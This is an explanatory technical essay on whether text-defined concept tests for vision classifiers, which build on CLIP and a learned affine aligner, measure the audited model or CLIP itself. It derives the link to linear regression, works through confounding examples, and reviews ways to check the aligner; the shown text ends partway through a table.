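# Whether text-defined concept tests probe the vision model or CLIP

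## How a concept test is built from text

A text-defined concept test checks whether an image-recognition network represents or uses a concept that the tester specifies only in words. Most such networks learned from images alone and cannot take a word as input, so the test takes the word's meaning from a second network that handles both pictures and text, usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. This saves effort because nobody has to collect pictures of the concept, and once an auditor has linked the two networks, testing a thousand more concepts takes little more effort than testing one.

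ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, includes the ibex, a wild goat with long curved horns. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier trained on ImageNet recognises the ibex by its horns or by something else often in the picture, such as bare rock. She types "horns", and the test returns high scores for ibex photographs.

The classifier contributed only part of that result. CLIP supplied the meaning of "horns", and in CLIP the word may also lie close to antlers, brass instruments or mountain animals in general. A learned map carried the classifier's internal values into CLIP's space, and that map was fitted on a set of images in which horns and rocky slopes may nearly always have appeared together. The high score could therefore come from the classifier, CLIP, the map or those images. From here on, "the vision model" means the network under audit,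 and "the reference model" means the one that gives the words their meaning.

### Concept directions from example images

A vision model has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called features. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, produces 2,048 features per image. The head turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. In most classifiers the head is a single linear layer.

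The text-based tests descend from a method that defined concepts by pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's feature space. To find the direction for "striped", they gathered photographs of striped things and random photographs, ran both groups through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of features apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

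With a CAV $v$ of length one, they could measure sensitivity: how much the logit $h_k$ for class $k$ changes when the features move a small step along $v$. This is a directional derivative,

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

A positive value means that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for that image. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. It ignores how large the sensitivity is, so a class that responds weakly to a concept on every image scores as high as one that responds strongly. Most of the text-based tests operate at the last layer. If the head is linear, the gradient there is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a given CAV can only be 0 or 1 (barring a sensitivity of exactly zero).

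Kim and colleagues also saw that the procedure always returns a direction, even when the "concept" is a random set of photographs. To guard against this, they retrained the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random images, and kept the concept only if a t-test showed that its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. CLIP gives the same vector for a phrase every time, so this safeguard needs some change before it can be used with text.

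Collecting the images takes the most work. Some of the TCAV experiments needed only 30 images per concept from a search engine, but someone still had to choose them for each new concept.

### CLIP

CLIP makes that work unnecessary. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both encoders output vectors in the same space. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs, and the objective was to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text while lowering it for every mismatched pair in the batch.

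CLIP can classify images without labelled examples. One embeds the image and the text of each class name, then picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

CLIP learned to match pictures with the text that accompanies them, and people who post a picture of an ibex do not usually list its parts. The similarity between an image and the word "horns" therefore reflects how the word is used with pictures on the web, not necessarily whether horns are visible.

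### From a phrase to a concept score

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) extended text-defined concept tests from CLIP to other networks in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*.

1. Put the concept into several template sentences. They took theirs from the CLIP paper, among them "a bad photo of the {}", "a photo of the large {}" and "a {} in a video game". For a setting such as "in a tree", they also filled in the name of every ImageNet class, so that no single object would colour the result.
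2. Embed every sentence with CLIP's text encoder and average the results. The average is the concept vector $t$.
3. Choose an alignment set $D$ of images. They used the ImageNet training images. Run each image through the vision model's encoder to get $f(x)$ and through CLIP's image encoder (the version called ViT-B/16) to get $c(x)$.
4. Fit an affine map, the aligner, that predicts the second vector from the first. An affine map multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$, and least squares fixes both:

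$$W, b = \arg\min_{W,b} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\| W^{\top} f(x) + b - c(x) \right\|_2^2 .$$

5. For any new image, compute the cosine similarity between the aligned features $W^{\top} f(x) + b$ and the concept vector $t$. This is the concept score.

Moayeri and colleagues restricted the aligner to affine maps because a more flexible map could change the meaning of the vision model's features, which they wanted to preserve as closely as possible. They also tried fitting the map to ImageNet class labels, with CLIP's embeddings of the class names as fixed targets. That version did about 5 percentage points better on classification tasks close to ImageNet and about 11 points worse on unrelated ones, presumably because a map fitted to class labels can discard information that doesn't help distinguish the classes.

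The aligner is fitted without any text. It learns to match image embeddings with other image embeddings, and the word "horns" is used only at the last step. This is why the method takes so little effort, but it also means that nothing in the fit guarantees that the mapping preserves information about horns. The test also doesn't use the vision model's head, so replacing the head's weights with random numbers would leave every concept score unchanged.

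### Two variants

The first variant maps in the opposite direction. In *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop version of the same work, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues describe learning a map from CLIP's space into the vision model's and sending the text embedding through it. The result is a CAV in the vision model's own space, ready for the sensitivity formula. (The forward version also defines such a direction, but implicitly, through $W$ and $t$ together.) They found the reverse map less effective, and suggested in the longer paper that this may be because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the feature spaces of most models they studied. Another possible cause is that the reverse map learns only from image embeddings, but the auditor then applies it to a text embedding.

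The second variant does without a general map. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, train a separate direction $v$ for each concept, directly in the vision model's feature space. They take a pool $R$ of probe images, compute CLIP's similarity between the concept's text and each image, and adjust $v$ until the vision model's features give the same similarities:

$$\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \left( \cos(v, f(x)) - \cos(t, c(x)) \right)^2 .$$

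Both networks stay frozen and only $v$ changes. For each concept, the pool held the 500 images that CLIP scored highest and the 500 it scored lowest.

This did not work well on its own. For a ResNet-18, directions trained this way separated images with and without a concept 67.2% of the time, against 68.9% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. Cosines in CLIP and in the vision model had quite different ranges, so $v$ could not match its targets. Huang and colleagues therefore rescaled CLIP's values to the mean and spread typical of the vision model's features, and accuracy rose to 74.9%. They then averaged over several prompts, as in the text-to-concept recipe, and gave more weight to probe images whose similarity to known examples of the concept was stable, which raised accuracy to about 77%.

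That last refinement needs known examples. The method is meant to train a direction without labelled data, but in these quality tests every concept came with 10 positive and 10 negative labelled images, and the training loss included the ordinary CAV loss on them. The 77% is therefore a result for directions trained on both text and labelled images. To check directions trained on text alone, Huang and colleagues took the 50 test images that CLIP matched best to the concept and counted how many were among the 100 images that the new direction scored highest. Between 73% and 86% were, depending on the vision model, compared with about 5% for a random direction. This shows that the direction copies CLIP well, but we learn rather little from it about what the vision model does with horns.

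The same paper's comparison with text-to-concept also needs some care. LG-CAV performs better, but Huang and colleagues describe text-to-concept as a map from CLIP into the vision model's space, a version its inventors had already found to be weaker.

### The aligner in current work

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) still uses the affine aligner, with the same loss. It takes the published weights where these exist and otherwise fits the aligner on a fifth of the ImageNet training images. Its system, TEXTER, finds the few neurons that contributed most to a prediction, synthesises an image that activates them strongly, and passes that image's features through the aligner instead of the original image's.

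Yamauchi and colleagues justify this indirect approach with a photograph that the classifier labelled "cat". Text-to-concept explained the label with "cushions". Cushions did take up much of the picture, but the researchers attribute the prediction to details such as the whisker spots.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, fit the affine map in both directions. They average the embeddings of several captions per concept, as before, and then subtract the mean from the image embeddings and from the concept embeddings, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its shared space. They then map an image's features into CLIP's space, erase a concept by editing the features so that its score falls to zero, map the result back, and classify it with the vision model's own head. If the prediction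 changes, they count the erased concept or set of concepts as necessary for the original prediction.

### Three different claims

"Cushions" correctly described the picture but, if Yamauchi and colleagues are right, did not explain the prediction. People use text-defined tests to support at least three claims, and a lot of confusion arises when people offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

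The weakest claim is that the concept is present in an image, for example that a photograph contains horns. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on RIVAL10, a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, each labelled for 28 attributes. They scored a ResNet-50's features for every attribute and obtained an average AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was highest for parts of objects and lowest for colours. This may be good enough for sorting a photo collection. But CLIP could have scored the photographs without the vision model, and for an auditor, success here is mostly evidence that the whole chain works.

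A stronger claim, about the encoder itself, is that the vision model's features encode the concept, meaning that something in $f(x)$ differs between horned and hornless animals because of the horns. Moayeri and colleagues make this claim when they conclude that networks learn far more than the concepts named in their training labels. As part of their evidence, they report that vision models trained without class labels reached 85% accuracy when sorting images into 17 broad categories by text. However, the aligner had already learned from CLIP's embeddings of the whole ImageNet training set, so some of the structure among those categories could have come from CLIP.

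The auditor in the ibex example wanted to establish the still stronger claim that the model's output depends on the concept. An encoder may represent horns in detail while the head gives them no weight in the ibex logit. The concept score is computed without the head, so even a high score cannot show that the output depends on the concept. Showing this requires a measurement that includes the head, such as sensitivity or erasure.

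A concept test also has to use the head of the model it is meant to explain. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new classifier whose only inputs were the 28 concept scores, so they could calculate exactly how much each concept added to each decision. In one example, the classifier mistook a truck for a ship because of the concept "blue", plausibly from the sky. That is a sound explanation of the new classifier, but the original ResNet-50 has a different head and may not make the same mistake.

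Passing through the original head does not remove CLIP and the aligner from the result either. When Canizales and colleagues ran their erasure test on several networks, the explanations for VGG19, an older design, relied most often on concepts with no sensible connection to the class. They wrote that the difference may come from how well the linear maps performed for that network rather than from its own logic.

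## What the test measures: CLIP's scores predicted from the vision model's features

An auditor trying to find out whether the vision model encodes horns could do so without an aligner to map between the two spaces. She could run CLIP on every photograph in the alignment set, record its "horns" score for each one, and use linear regression to predict those scores from the vision model's features. The regression coefficients would be exactly the concept direction that she would get from the aligner and the word "horns".

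A text-defined concept score is a prediction of CLIP's score for an image, computed from the vision model's features. This follows from the formula for linear regression, so it holds for any vision model and any phrase.

### From the aligner to a single regression

For now, let the concept score be a plain dot product between the aligned features and the concept vector. Multiplying out gives

$$t \cdot \left( W^{\top} f(x) + b \right) = (Wt) \cdot f(x) + t \cdot b .$$

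The last term is the same for every image. The rest is a weighted sum of the vision model's features, and $Wt$ holds the weights. This is the concept direction. (Some papers write the aligner as $Wz + b$, with $z$ for the features, and in that notation the direction is $W^{\top} t$.)

The weights come from the fit. Put the features of the alignment images into a matrix $F$, one row per image, and subtract the average row. Do the same with CLIP's image embeddings to get $C$. The least-squares solution is standard, and *LFFR* (2024), a paper on regression with several outputs, gives it as the pseudo-inverse of the inputs times the targets:

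$$W = F^{+} C .$$

The pseudo-inverse $F^{+}$ does for a non-square matrix roughly what $1/F$ does for a number, and it depends only on the vision model's features. Now multiply both sides by $t$:

$$Wt = F^{+} (Ct) .$$

$Ct$ is a column with one entry per alignment image, equal to CLIP's score for the concept on that image, $t \cdot c(x)$, minus the average score. So the right-hand side is the same least-squares formula with CLIP's score as the only target. The constants also match, since $t \cdot b$ is the intercept of that regression.

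We can see this without matrices. Squared error adds up over the outputs, so a regression with several outputs is equivalent to a separate regression for each output, as *Higher-Order Low-Rank Regression* (2016) points out. (*Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) gives the same result for a map with an added constant.) If we rotate CLIP's space until one axis points along $t$, the squared error doesn't change, so the fit still splits into one regression per axis. The regression for the axis along $t$ is the "horns" regression, and the other 511 dimensions of CLIP's space don't influence it. The same aligner can therefore fit well for "dog" and badly for "horns".

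A linear probe is a linear model trained on frozen features to predict some property. The CAV of Kim and colleagues is a linear probe whose labels come from a person sorting photographs into striped and random. A text-defined test is also a linear probe, but its labels come from CLIP, which gives every image a graded score instead of a yes or no.

Moayeri and colleagues trained the aligner by stochastic gradient descent instead of computing the pseudo-inverse. They rescaled the features to a fixed variance and trained for six epochs with a small weight decay, which is a penalty on squared weights. The identity still holds, because the penalty and each step of gradient descent keep the solution linear in the targets. Even if training stops early, $Wt$ equals the single "horns" probe trained with the same settings and batches, starting from the initial $W$ times $t$. An optimiser such as Adam,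 which rescales each weight's step separately, would break the exact equality. The identity also doesn't cover the aligner fitted to ImageNet class labels, because its targets are not CLIP's image embeddings.

### What cosine similarity changes

The published tests use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Dividing by the length of $t$ is harmless because that length is the same for every image. But the length of the aligned features varies between images and depends on all of CLIP's dimensions, most of which are unrelated to horns.

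The length doesn't matter when the auditor compares two concepts on one image, because it cancels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, where they wanted to prove statements such as "whenever the classifier predicts truck, the score for wheels is higher than the score for ears". Cancelling the length from both sides leaves a linear inequality, which a solver can check in seconds.

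When comparing images on one concept, the length of their aligned features can change the ranking. Let $t$ have length one. An image whose aligned features have dot product 3.0 with $t$ and length 10 gets a cosine of 0.30. An image with dot product 2.8 and length 8 gets 0.35, so it ranks higher. Sorting photographs by concept and computing an AUROC both compare images in this way. In these cases, the identity describes the dot product in the score's numerator but not the feature length that divides it.

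A score's cosine and dot product have the same sign and reach zero at the same point. Erasing a concept until its cosine is zero therefore sets CLIP's predicted score to zero, measured from whatever zero point the auditor has chosen.

That choice matters when researchers subtract averages first, as Canizales and colleagues do. Subtracting the average image embedding shifts all of CLIP's scores for a concept by the same constant. Subtracting an average from the concept vector changes the labels, so the probe predicts how much better an image matches "horns" than the average concept, rather than how well it matches "horns". Centring also gives images close to the average very short vectors, and dividing by their length magnifies small differences.

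An auditor can avoid these complications by scaling $t$ and CLIP's image embeddings to length one before fitting the aligner, and using the dot product at the end. The labels are then CLIP's cosine similarities, and the concept score is a linear prediction of them.

### Whose result is it?

People who run these tests usually describe the result as a fact about the vision model, and they have a good argument. Once the aligner is in place, the test never runs CLIP's image encoder on a new image, so any difference between two images' scores must come from a difference in the vision model's features. If those features are identical for a horned and a hornless animal, the two will get identical scores, no matter how easily CLIP tells them apart.

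Two photographs in the paper by Mangal and colleagues illustrate this. CLIP correctly classified the first as a plane, but the audited ResNet-18 classified it as a ship. When the researchers passed the ResNet-18's features through the aligner and into CLIP's text-based classifier, the result was also "ship". The second photograph shows a ship that the ResNet-18 classified as a frog, and CLIP's classifier labelled the aligned features "frog" too. Mangal and colleagues present the two cases as flaws in the alignment, but they are encouraging for an audit, because CLIP classified both photographs correctly and the mistakes must therefore have come from the vision model's features.

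The predictions can even be better than CLIP's own scores. Most of the ImageNet-trained models that Moayeri and colleagues tested beat CLIP at naming colours, although the aligner had learned from CLIP alone. This can happen if CLIP's errors are unrelated to the vision model's features, because the regression then averages the errors out. The principle is sound, but I would not rely on this result because the colour test consisted of eleven images, one flat patch per colour.

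The argument that the test probes CLIP starts from the fact that "horns" appears in $F^{+}(Ct)$ only through $Ct$, the list of CLIP's scores. No person checks those scores, and the vision model doesn't affect them. If CLIP gives two phrases the same scores across the alignment set, they get the same concept direction, even if the vision model clearly distinguishes the things they name.

Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a dataset of photographs with attribute labels, and wrote 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, such as a higher score for wheels than for wings. With CLIP alone, the comparisons held consistently except where they involved "text", one of the attributes typical of trucks. They report similar trends when the ResNet-18 and the aligner replace CLIP's image encoder, and they take this as a sign of good alignment. But we should also expect similar trends from a probe trained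 on CLIP's scores. If the exception for "text" carried over, an auditor who saw only the ResNet-18 results might have blamed that model for a weakness that was already in CLIP.

A perfect aligner would make the problem worse in one respect. Mangal and colleagues call an alignment faithful if the map reproduces CLIP's embedding exactly for every image. Every vision model with a faithful alignment would get the same concept scores as CLIP, so we would learn only that CLIP's whole embedding can be computed linearly from the vision model's features.

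Both arguments are correct. The features predict CLIP's "horns" score, which is a finding about the vision model. Concluding that the features encode horns requires assuming that CLIP's score follows horns, and that the regression picked up horns rather than something that tends to accompany them. Formal proof doesn't remove these assumptions, and Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to the way they turn concepts into scores.

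### Example A: CLIP's score mixes horns with grass

Take a vision model with just two features, grass and horns, and let it measure both perfectly. The fault lies with CLIP, whose score for "horns" is

$$0.5 \times \text{grass} + 0.5 \times \text{horns} .$$

The regression recovers this formula exactly, provided that grass and horns don't always go together in the alignment set. The concept direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The fit is perfect, with an $R^2$ of 1. ($R^2$ is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target, so 1 means no error and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.)

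Now suppose the head computes the "goat" logit with weights $(1, 0)$. It looks at grass and ignores horns. The sensitivity is

$$(1, 0) \cdot (0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 ,$$

or 0.71 if the auditor first scales the direction to length one. She would report that the goat class responds to horns. With the true horns direction, $(0, 1)$, the sensitivity would have been zero.

A head with weights $(0, 1)$, which uses only horns, also gets 0.5, so the test cannot distinguish the two heads. A head with weights $(1, -1)$, which counts horns as evidence against a goat, gets zero and so appears insensitive to horns.

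Erasure fails as well. A photograph of a meadow with no animal in it has features $(1, 0)$ and a "horns" score of 0.5. If the auditor erases "horns" by making the smallest change that brings the score to zero, the features become $(0.5, -0.5)$. The goat logit then drops from 1 to 0.5, even though the photograph has no horns and the head ignores horns.

### Example B: the vision model encodes only grass

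Now suppose CLIP's "horns" score is perfect and measures only horns. The vision model has a single feature, grass, which provides its only information about horns. In the alignment set, the horns score and the grass feature have a correlation of 0.8, and both have mean zero and variance one.

The best linear prediction of horns from grass is then $0.8 \times \text{grass}$. Its mean squared error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.64. A goat head with weight 1 on grass has a sensitivity of 0.8 to "horns", even though the network has no representation of horns.

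Next, apply the same direction to images in which grass and horns are unrelated. The error is now the variance of $\text{horns} - 0.8 \times \text{grass}$, which is $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - 1.64 = -0.64 .$$

The prediction is now worse than always guessing the average. If the correlation in the new images is $\rho$ and the variances stay at one, then $R^2 = 1.6\rho - 0.64$. This is positive whenever $\rho$ is above 0.4, so the correlation can fall from 0.8 to 0.4 before the prediction does no better than guessing the average. Held-out photographs from the same source as the alignment set would still have a correlation of 0.8 and an $R^2$ of 0.64, so they would not reveal the failure.

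In both examples the auditor sees a goat class that seems to respond to horns, though the head uses only grass, but the remedies differ. In example A the vision model encodes horns, and a better reference model would give the right direction. Checking the fit cannot expose the error, because $R^2$ stays at 1 on any set of images. In example B a better reference model would change nothing, because CLIP's scores were already right. An alignment set in which horns and grass are unrelated would help, because the regression would then give grass a weight of zero and the auditor would learn that the features hold no information about horns. She needs separate control experiments to find out which case she is in.

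### LG-CAV and TextCAVs

LG-CAV doesn't use an aligner, but it has the same structure. For each concept, Huang and colleagues in effect regress CLIP's scores on the vision model's features, and they also use CLIP to choose the probe images. If CLIP's "horns" score were based half on grass, LG-CAV would learn a direction based half on grass.

The main difference between a cosine and an ordinary regression is scale. A regression has free coefficients and an intercept, so it can stretch and shift its predictions to fit the labels. A cosine can't, which is why Huang and colleagues had to rescale CLIP's scores. In an ordinary regression, the same rescaling would have changed the intercept and the length of the direction, but not where the direction points. The rescaling made the labels easier to match without changing what they mean.

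The labelled photographs in the quality tests gave the concept a second definition besides CLIP's, but a test that uses only text has just CLIP's definition.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, use the reverse map, from CLIP's space into the vision model's. With a linear head, the auditor can then compute the sensitivity from the mapped text and the head's weights, and needs no images at all once the map exists. A reverse map predicts the vision model's features from CLIP's embeddings, so it isn't a probe for CLIP's score. For a plain least-squares map, however, the algebra gives a close relative:

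$$F^{\top} u, \qquad u = (C^{+})^{\top} t .$$

The direction is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the vision model's features for the alignment images. The weights $u$ depend only on CLIP and the phrase. If the "horns" score were the only dimension of CLIP's space in the two examples, the reverse map would return the same mixture of grass and horns in example A and the same grass direction in example B, apart from length.

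In training TextCAVs, Nicolson and colleagues fit maps in both directions and also penalise them when a vector, including a text embedding, does not return to its starting point after being mapped across and back. Unlike the plain aligner, this method uses text in the fit, but it adds no outside evidence about what the text means, since the text embeddings come from the same reference model.

### Where errors can enter

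Nicolson and colleagues tested a chest X-ray classifier with 5,000 sentences from radiology reports and ranked the sentences by sensitivity. One of the top five sentences for the class "No Finding", meaning a normal X-ray, was about a fractured wire in the breastbone. They suggested that the classifier might use unexpected features, the map might be imperfect, or the gradients might be noisy, but said it is difficult to tell which.

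The third suggestion seems doubtful for their set-up because they worked at the last layer, where the gradient is the head's weights for the class, so any noise in it comes from the classifier. More importantly, the list leaves out the reference model, BiomedCLIP, a relative of CLIP for medical images. If BiomedCLIP places that sentence close to descriptions of normal X-rays, the classifier and the map could both work correctly and the result would look just as odd.

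The formula $F^{+}(Ct)$ suggests several things that can affect the concept direction, starting with the words, which enter through $t$. CLIP's vector for "horns" may represent brass instruments, and a phrase that was rare in CLIP's training data still gets a vector and therefore a concept direction.

CLIP's image scores, $Ct$, can be wrong even if the phrase is well chosen, as in example A. In practice, this may be hard to distinguish from a problem with the words. Canizales and colleagues also audited CLIP itself as a classifier of satellite images, which should not need an aligner to map to a second network. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that covered the most images of annual crops. The aligner is unlikely to explain this result. Either the words mean something unusual in CLIP's space, or CLIP's scores for these images depend on something other than fairies and coal.

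The alignment set determines which images make up the rows of $F$ and $C$. It can make a concept appear where there is none, as in Example B, and it can also hide one that is there. Moayeri and colleagues found that most ImageNet-trained models did only slightly better than chance at recognising digits by text, and suggested that the models may have no notion of what distinguishes one digit from another. That may be true, but their aligner was trained on ImageNet photographs, few of which show digits. CLIP's scores for "the digit 7" on photographs of dogs and furniture give the regression very little information about sevens, whatever the vision model's features contain.

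Finally, the map may fit badly even when the words, the scores and the images are all sound. Suppose CLIP measures horns perfectly and the vision model encodes both grass and horns, with a correlation of 0.8 between them in the alignment set. Exact least squares finds the right direction, $(0, 1)$, where the first coordinate is grass and the second is horns. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the coefficients changes the solution to about $(0.14, 0.81)$, because spreading weight over correlated features lowers the penalty. A head that uses only grass then shows a sensitivity of 0.14 to horns. A linear map may also miss horns that the vision model does encode, if no weighted sum of its features can recover them.

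## Checking the learned map between the two models

A badly fitting map is the easiest of these errors to look for. An auditor can hold some images out of the alignment set and compare their aligned features with CLIP's own embeddings. Researchers usually report R² and retained accuracy, but both can be high even when the map has lost the concept the auditor wants to test.

### R² and retained accuracy

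To get a single R² for the whole map, one can add up the squared errors over all of CLIP's dimensions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left\| W^{\top} f(x) + b - c(x) \right\|^2}{\sum_x \left\| c(x) - \bar{c} \right\|^2} ,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is CLIP's average embedding. Moayeri and colleagues report values above 0.6 for many pairs of models on held-out ImageNet images. Mangal and colleagues obtained 0.786 when they mapped a ResNet-18 to CLIP, with RIVAL10 photographs for both fitting and testing. They also cite a mean squared error of 0.963 as a sign of good alignment, but this seems to be the same number in another form. Moayeri and colleagues, whose training recipe they followed, rescale features to a variance of 4.5, and 4.5 × (1 − 0.786) is 0.963.

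CLIP's space has 512 dimensions here, so an average direction in it carries about 0.2% of the variance. A map could lose "horns" completely and its overall R² might fall by only 0.002. The auditor needs an R² for the concept itself. Because the aligner amounts to a separate regression for each direction, she can get one by comparing the predicted "horns" scores with CLIP's:

$$R^2_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left( t \cdot (W^{\top} f(x) + b) - t \cdot c(x) \right)^2}{\sum_x \left( t \cdot c(x) - t \cdot \bar{c} \right)^2} .$$

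Retained accuracy measures how well the map preserves class information. It is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on the aligned features, divided by its accuracy on the target model's own features. When the target is CLIP, the classifier is the text-based one. The ratio can exceed 1 because a better encoder can improve on the target model's features.

A map can do well on both measures even if the vision model doesn't represent horns. Suppose the model's features identify only the species, so a horned ibex and a hornless one get identical features. Retained accuracy is perfect. Suppose also that 80% of the variance in CLIP's "horns" score comes from differences between species, such as ibexes and frogs, and 20% from differences among photographs of the same species. The best map predicts each species' average score, which gives an R² of 0.8.

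To expose this, the auditor can subtract each class's average from both the predicted and the actual scores before computing $R^2_t$, which gives zero in the example. But she needs classes in which the concept varies. Nearly every ibex photograph shows horns, so sheep and deer would be more informative.

Results on RIVAL10 show that concept scores can predict an image's class accurately while identifying its attributes less reliably. The classifier that Moayeri and colleagues built from 28 concept scores reached 93.8% accuracy on the ten classes, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier achieves with the human attribute labels. But the scores identified the attributes with an average AUROC of only 0.8.

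### What the aligned features could name

Moayeri and colleagues also tested their maps by using CLIP's text embeddings to classify the aligned features. The vision models had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP image encoder had about 80 million.

The 85% accuracy for models trained without class labels comes from a task with 17 categories, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, where guessing would score about 6%. The aligner was trained on ImageNet photographs, which may explain part of that result. But the models also did well on datasets the aligner was not trained on, including the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, and in a few cases they beat CLIP.

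A ResNet trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image, designed to fool a classifier) was an exception to the near-chance results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was about twice as accurate as the other vision models. Its aligner had learned from the same photographs and CLIP embeddings as theirs, so the advantage came from its features. The shortage of digits in the alignment set therefore can't fully explain why the ordinary ResNets failed. The adversarially trained ResNet still did far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly.

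The vision models' lead over CLIP on colours is less informative. The test uses eleven flat patches, so each one changes the score by 9 percentage points, and naming a uniform swatch differs from recognising the colour of an object in a photograph.

Where a vision model beats CLIP, its features hold information that CLIP's scores capture less well. The concept direction may still be wrong, because a probe can be more accurate than the labeller it learned from while repeating the labeller's systematic errors.

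For example, let CLIP's score be

$$\text{horns} + 0.5 \times \text{grass} + \text{noise} ,$$

where the three parts are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. The vision model measures horns and grass perfectly, and its features are unrelated to the noise. The regression then returns $\text{horns} + 0.5 \times \text{grass}$. CLIP's score has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2.25} = 0.67$ with real horns, and the prediction has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$. The probe is much better than CLIP at detecting horns, but it has kept all of the grass. A head that uses only grass would show a sensitivity of 0.5 to "horns".

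The fit in this example has an R² of $1.25/2.25 = 0.56$. Without the noise, the R² would be 1 and the concept direction would be the same. A low R² can therefore result from noise in CLIP's scores even when the direction is right.

### Concept orderings and planted faults

Mangal and colleagues checked the map with attribute comparisons as well as R². They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training images had it, and paired relevant attributes with irrelevant ones. This gave the 72 comparisons for trucks and 450 for the other nine classes. For each comparison, they measured the share of the class's test images on which it held.

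This method checks the words, CLIP and the map together. It needs no attribute labels for individual images if an expert can write down the comparisons. However, a map that preserves only the class would pass. If it sent every truck to CLIP's average truck embedding, wheels would score higher than ears even for a truck photographed from above with its wheels out of sight.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of map to locate faults in the same ResNet-18. They take an image that the ResNet-18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, map the ResNet-18's features into CLIP's space, and pass them to CLIP's text-based classifier. If the resulting label is wrong, they attribute the error to the ResNet-18's encoder, and if it is right, to the head. Of 145 such images, they assigned 61 to the encoder and 84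 to the head. The method depends on a good map, since a bad one could also make the label wrong, and the error would still be attributed to the encoder.

To validate the method, they damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged two neurons in each of the encoder's convolutional layers, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged only the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head.

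The second experiment also provides a check on the map. Damaging the head leaves the aligned features unchanged, so the 101 cases are images that CLIP's classifier gets wrong when given those features. They make up about 2% of the total. Among the 145 images that the undamaged ResNet-18 had misclassified, CLIP's classifier got 42% wrong from the aligned features. Its errors on these features therefore occur mainly where the ResNet-18 also errs, which is good evidence that the features carry the ResNet-18's own information about the class.

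The method was less successful when Hu and colleagues damaged one block of the encoder. It attributed 3,064 of the 4,247 errors to the head, which they had not touched. In those cases, the aligned features still led CLIP's classifier to the right class even though the ResNet-18's output was wrong. An auditor who looked only at text-based scores could have concluded that the model was working properly.

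They then treated the damaged block as part of the head and fitted a new map to the features of an earlier layer. This map had an R² of 0.749, which they call comparable to the original 0.786. Because the damage now came after the mapped features, the number of errors that the method attributed to the encoder again reflects how often those features led to the wrong class. This happened for 438 of the 4,247 images, or about 10%, compared with 2% for the original map. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images are not identical, but the new map's R² was 0.04 lower and its features led to the wrong class almost five times as often.

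Hu and colleagues looked for further support in the concept orderings. Among truck images, those with encoder errors differed from correctly classified ones by an average of 0.115 in how often each comparison held, while those with head errors differed by 0.077. They expected this pattern, but the groups contained only 8 and 14 images, and chance alone would make the differences in the smaller group about 1.3 times as large. The two measures also use the same aligned features, so they would probably agree somewhat even if the map were poor.

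### Three checks on a round trip

Tests that edit features in CLIP's space also need a map back to the vision model's space, so that the vision model's head can classify the result. Canizales and colleagues check both maps with CAVs trained on labelled photographs, which define each concept without relying on CLIP. Each of these CAVs is a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) trained to output 1 for images with the concept and 0 for images without it.

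Let $a_c(z)$ be the CAV's output for concept $c$ on the vision model's features $z$. Let $m$ map features into CLIP's space, let $r$ map them back, and let $e_c$ erase concept $c$ in CLIP's space. The first check asks whether the strength of a concept survives the round trip:

$$\frac{|a_c(z) - a_c(r(m(z)))|}{|a_c(z)|} \le \beta .$$

The second asks whether a concept is weaker after erasure than after a round trip without erasure:

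$$a_c(r(m(z))) > a_c(r(e_c(m(z)))) .$$

The third asks whether erasing another concept, $d$, leaves $c$ roughly as it was:

$$\frac{|a_c(z) - a_c(r(e_d(m(z))))|}{|a_c(z)|} \le \gamma .$$

Canizales and colleagues report these strengths for a set of hand-picked images:

| Vision model | Concept | Original | After round trip | Wings erased | Horns erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
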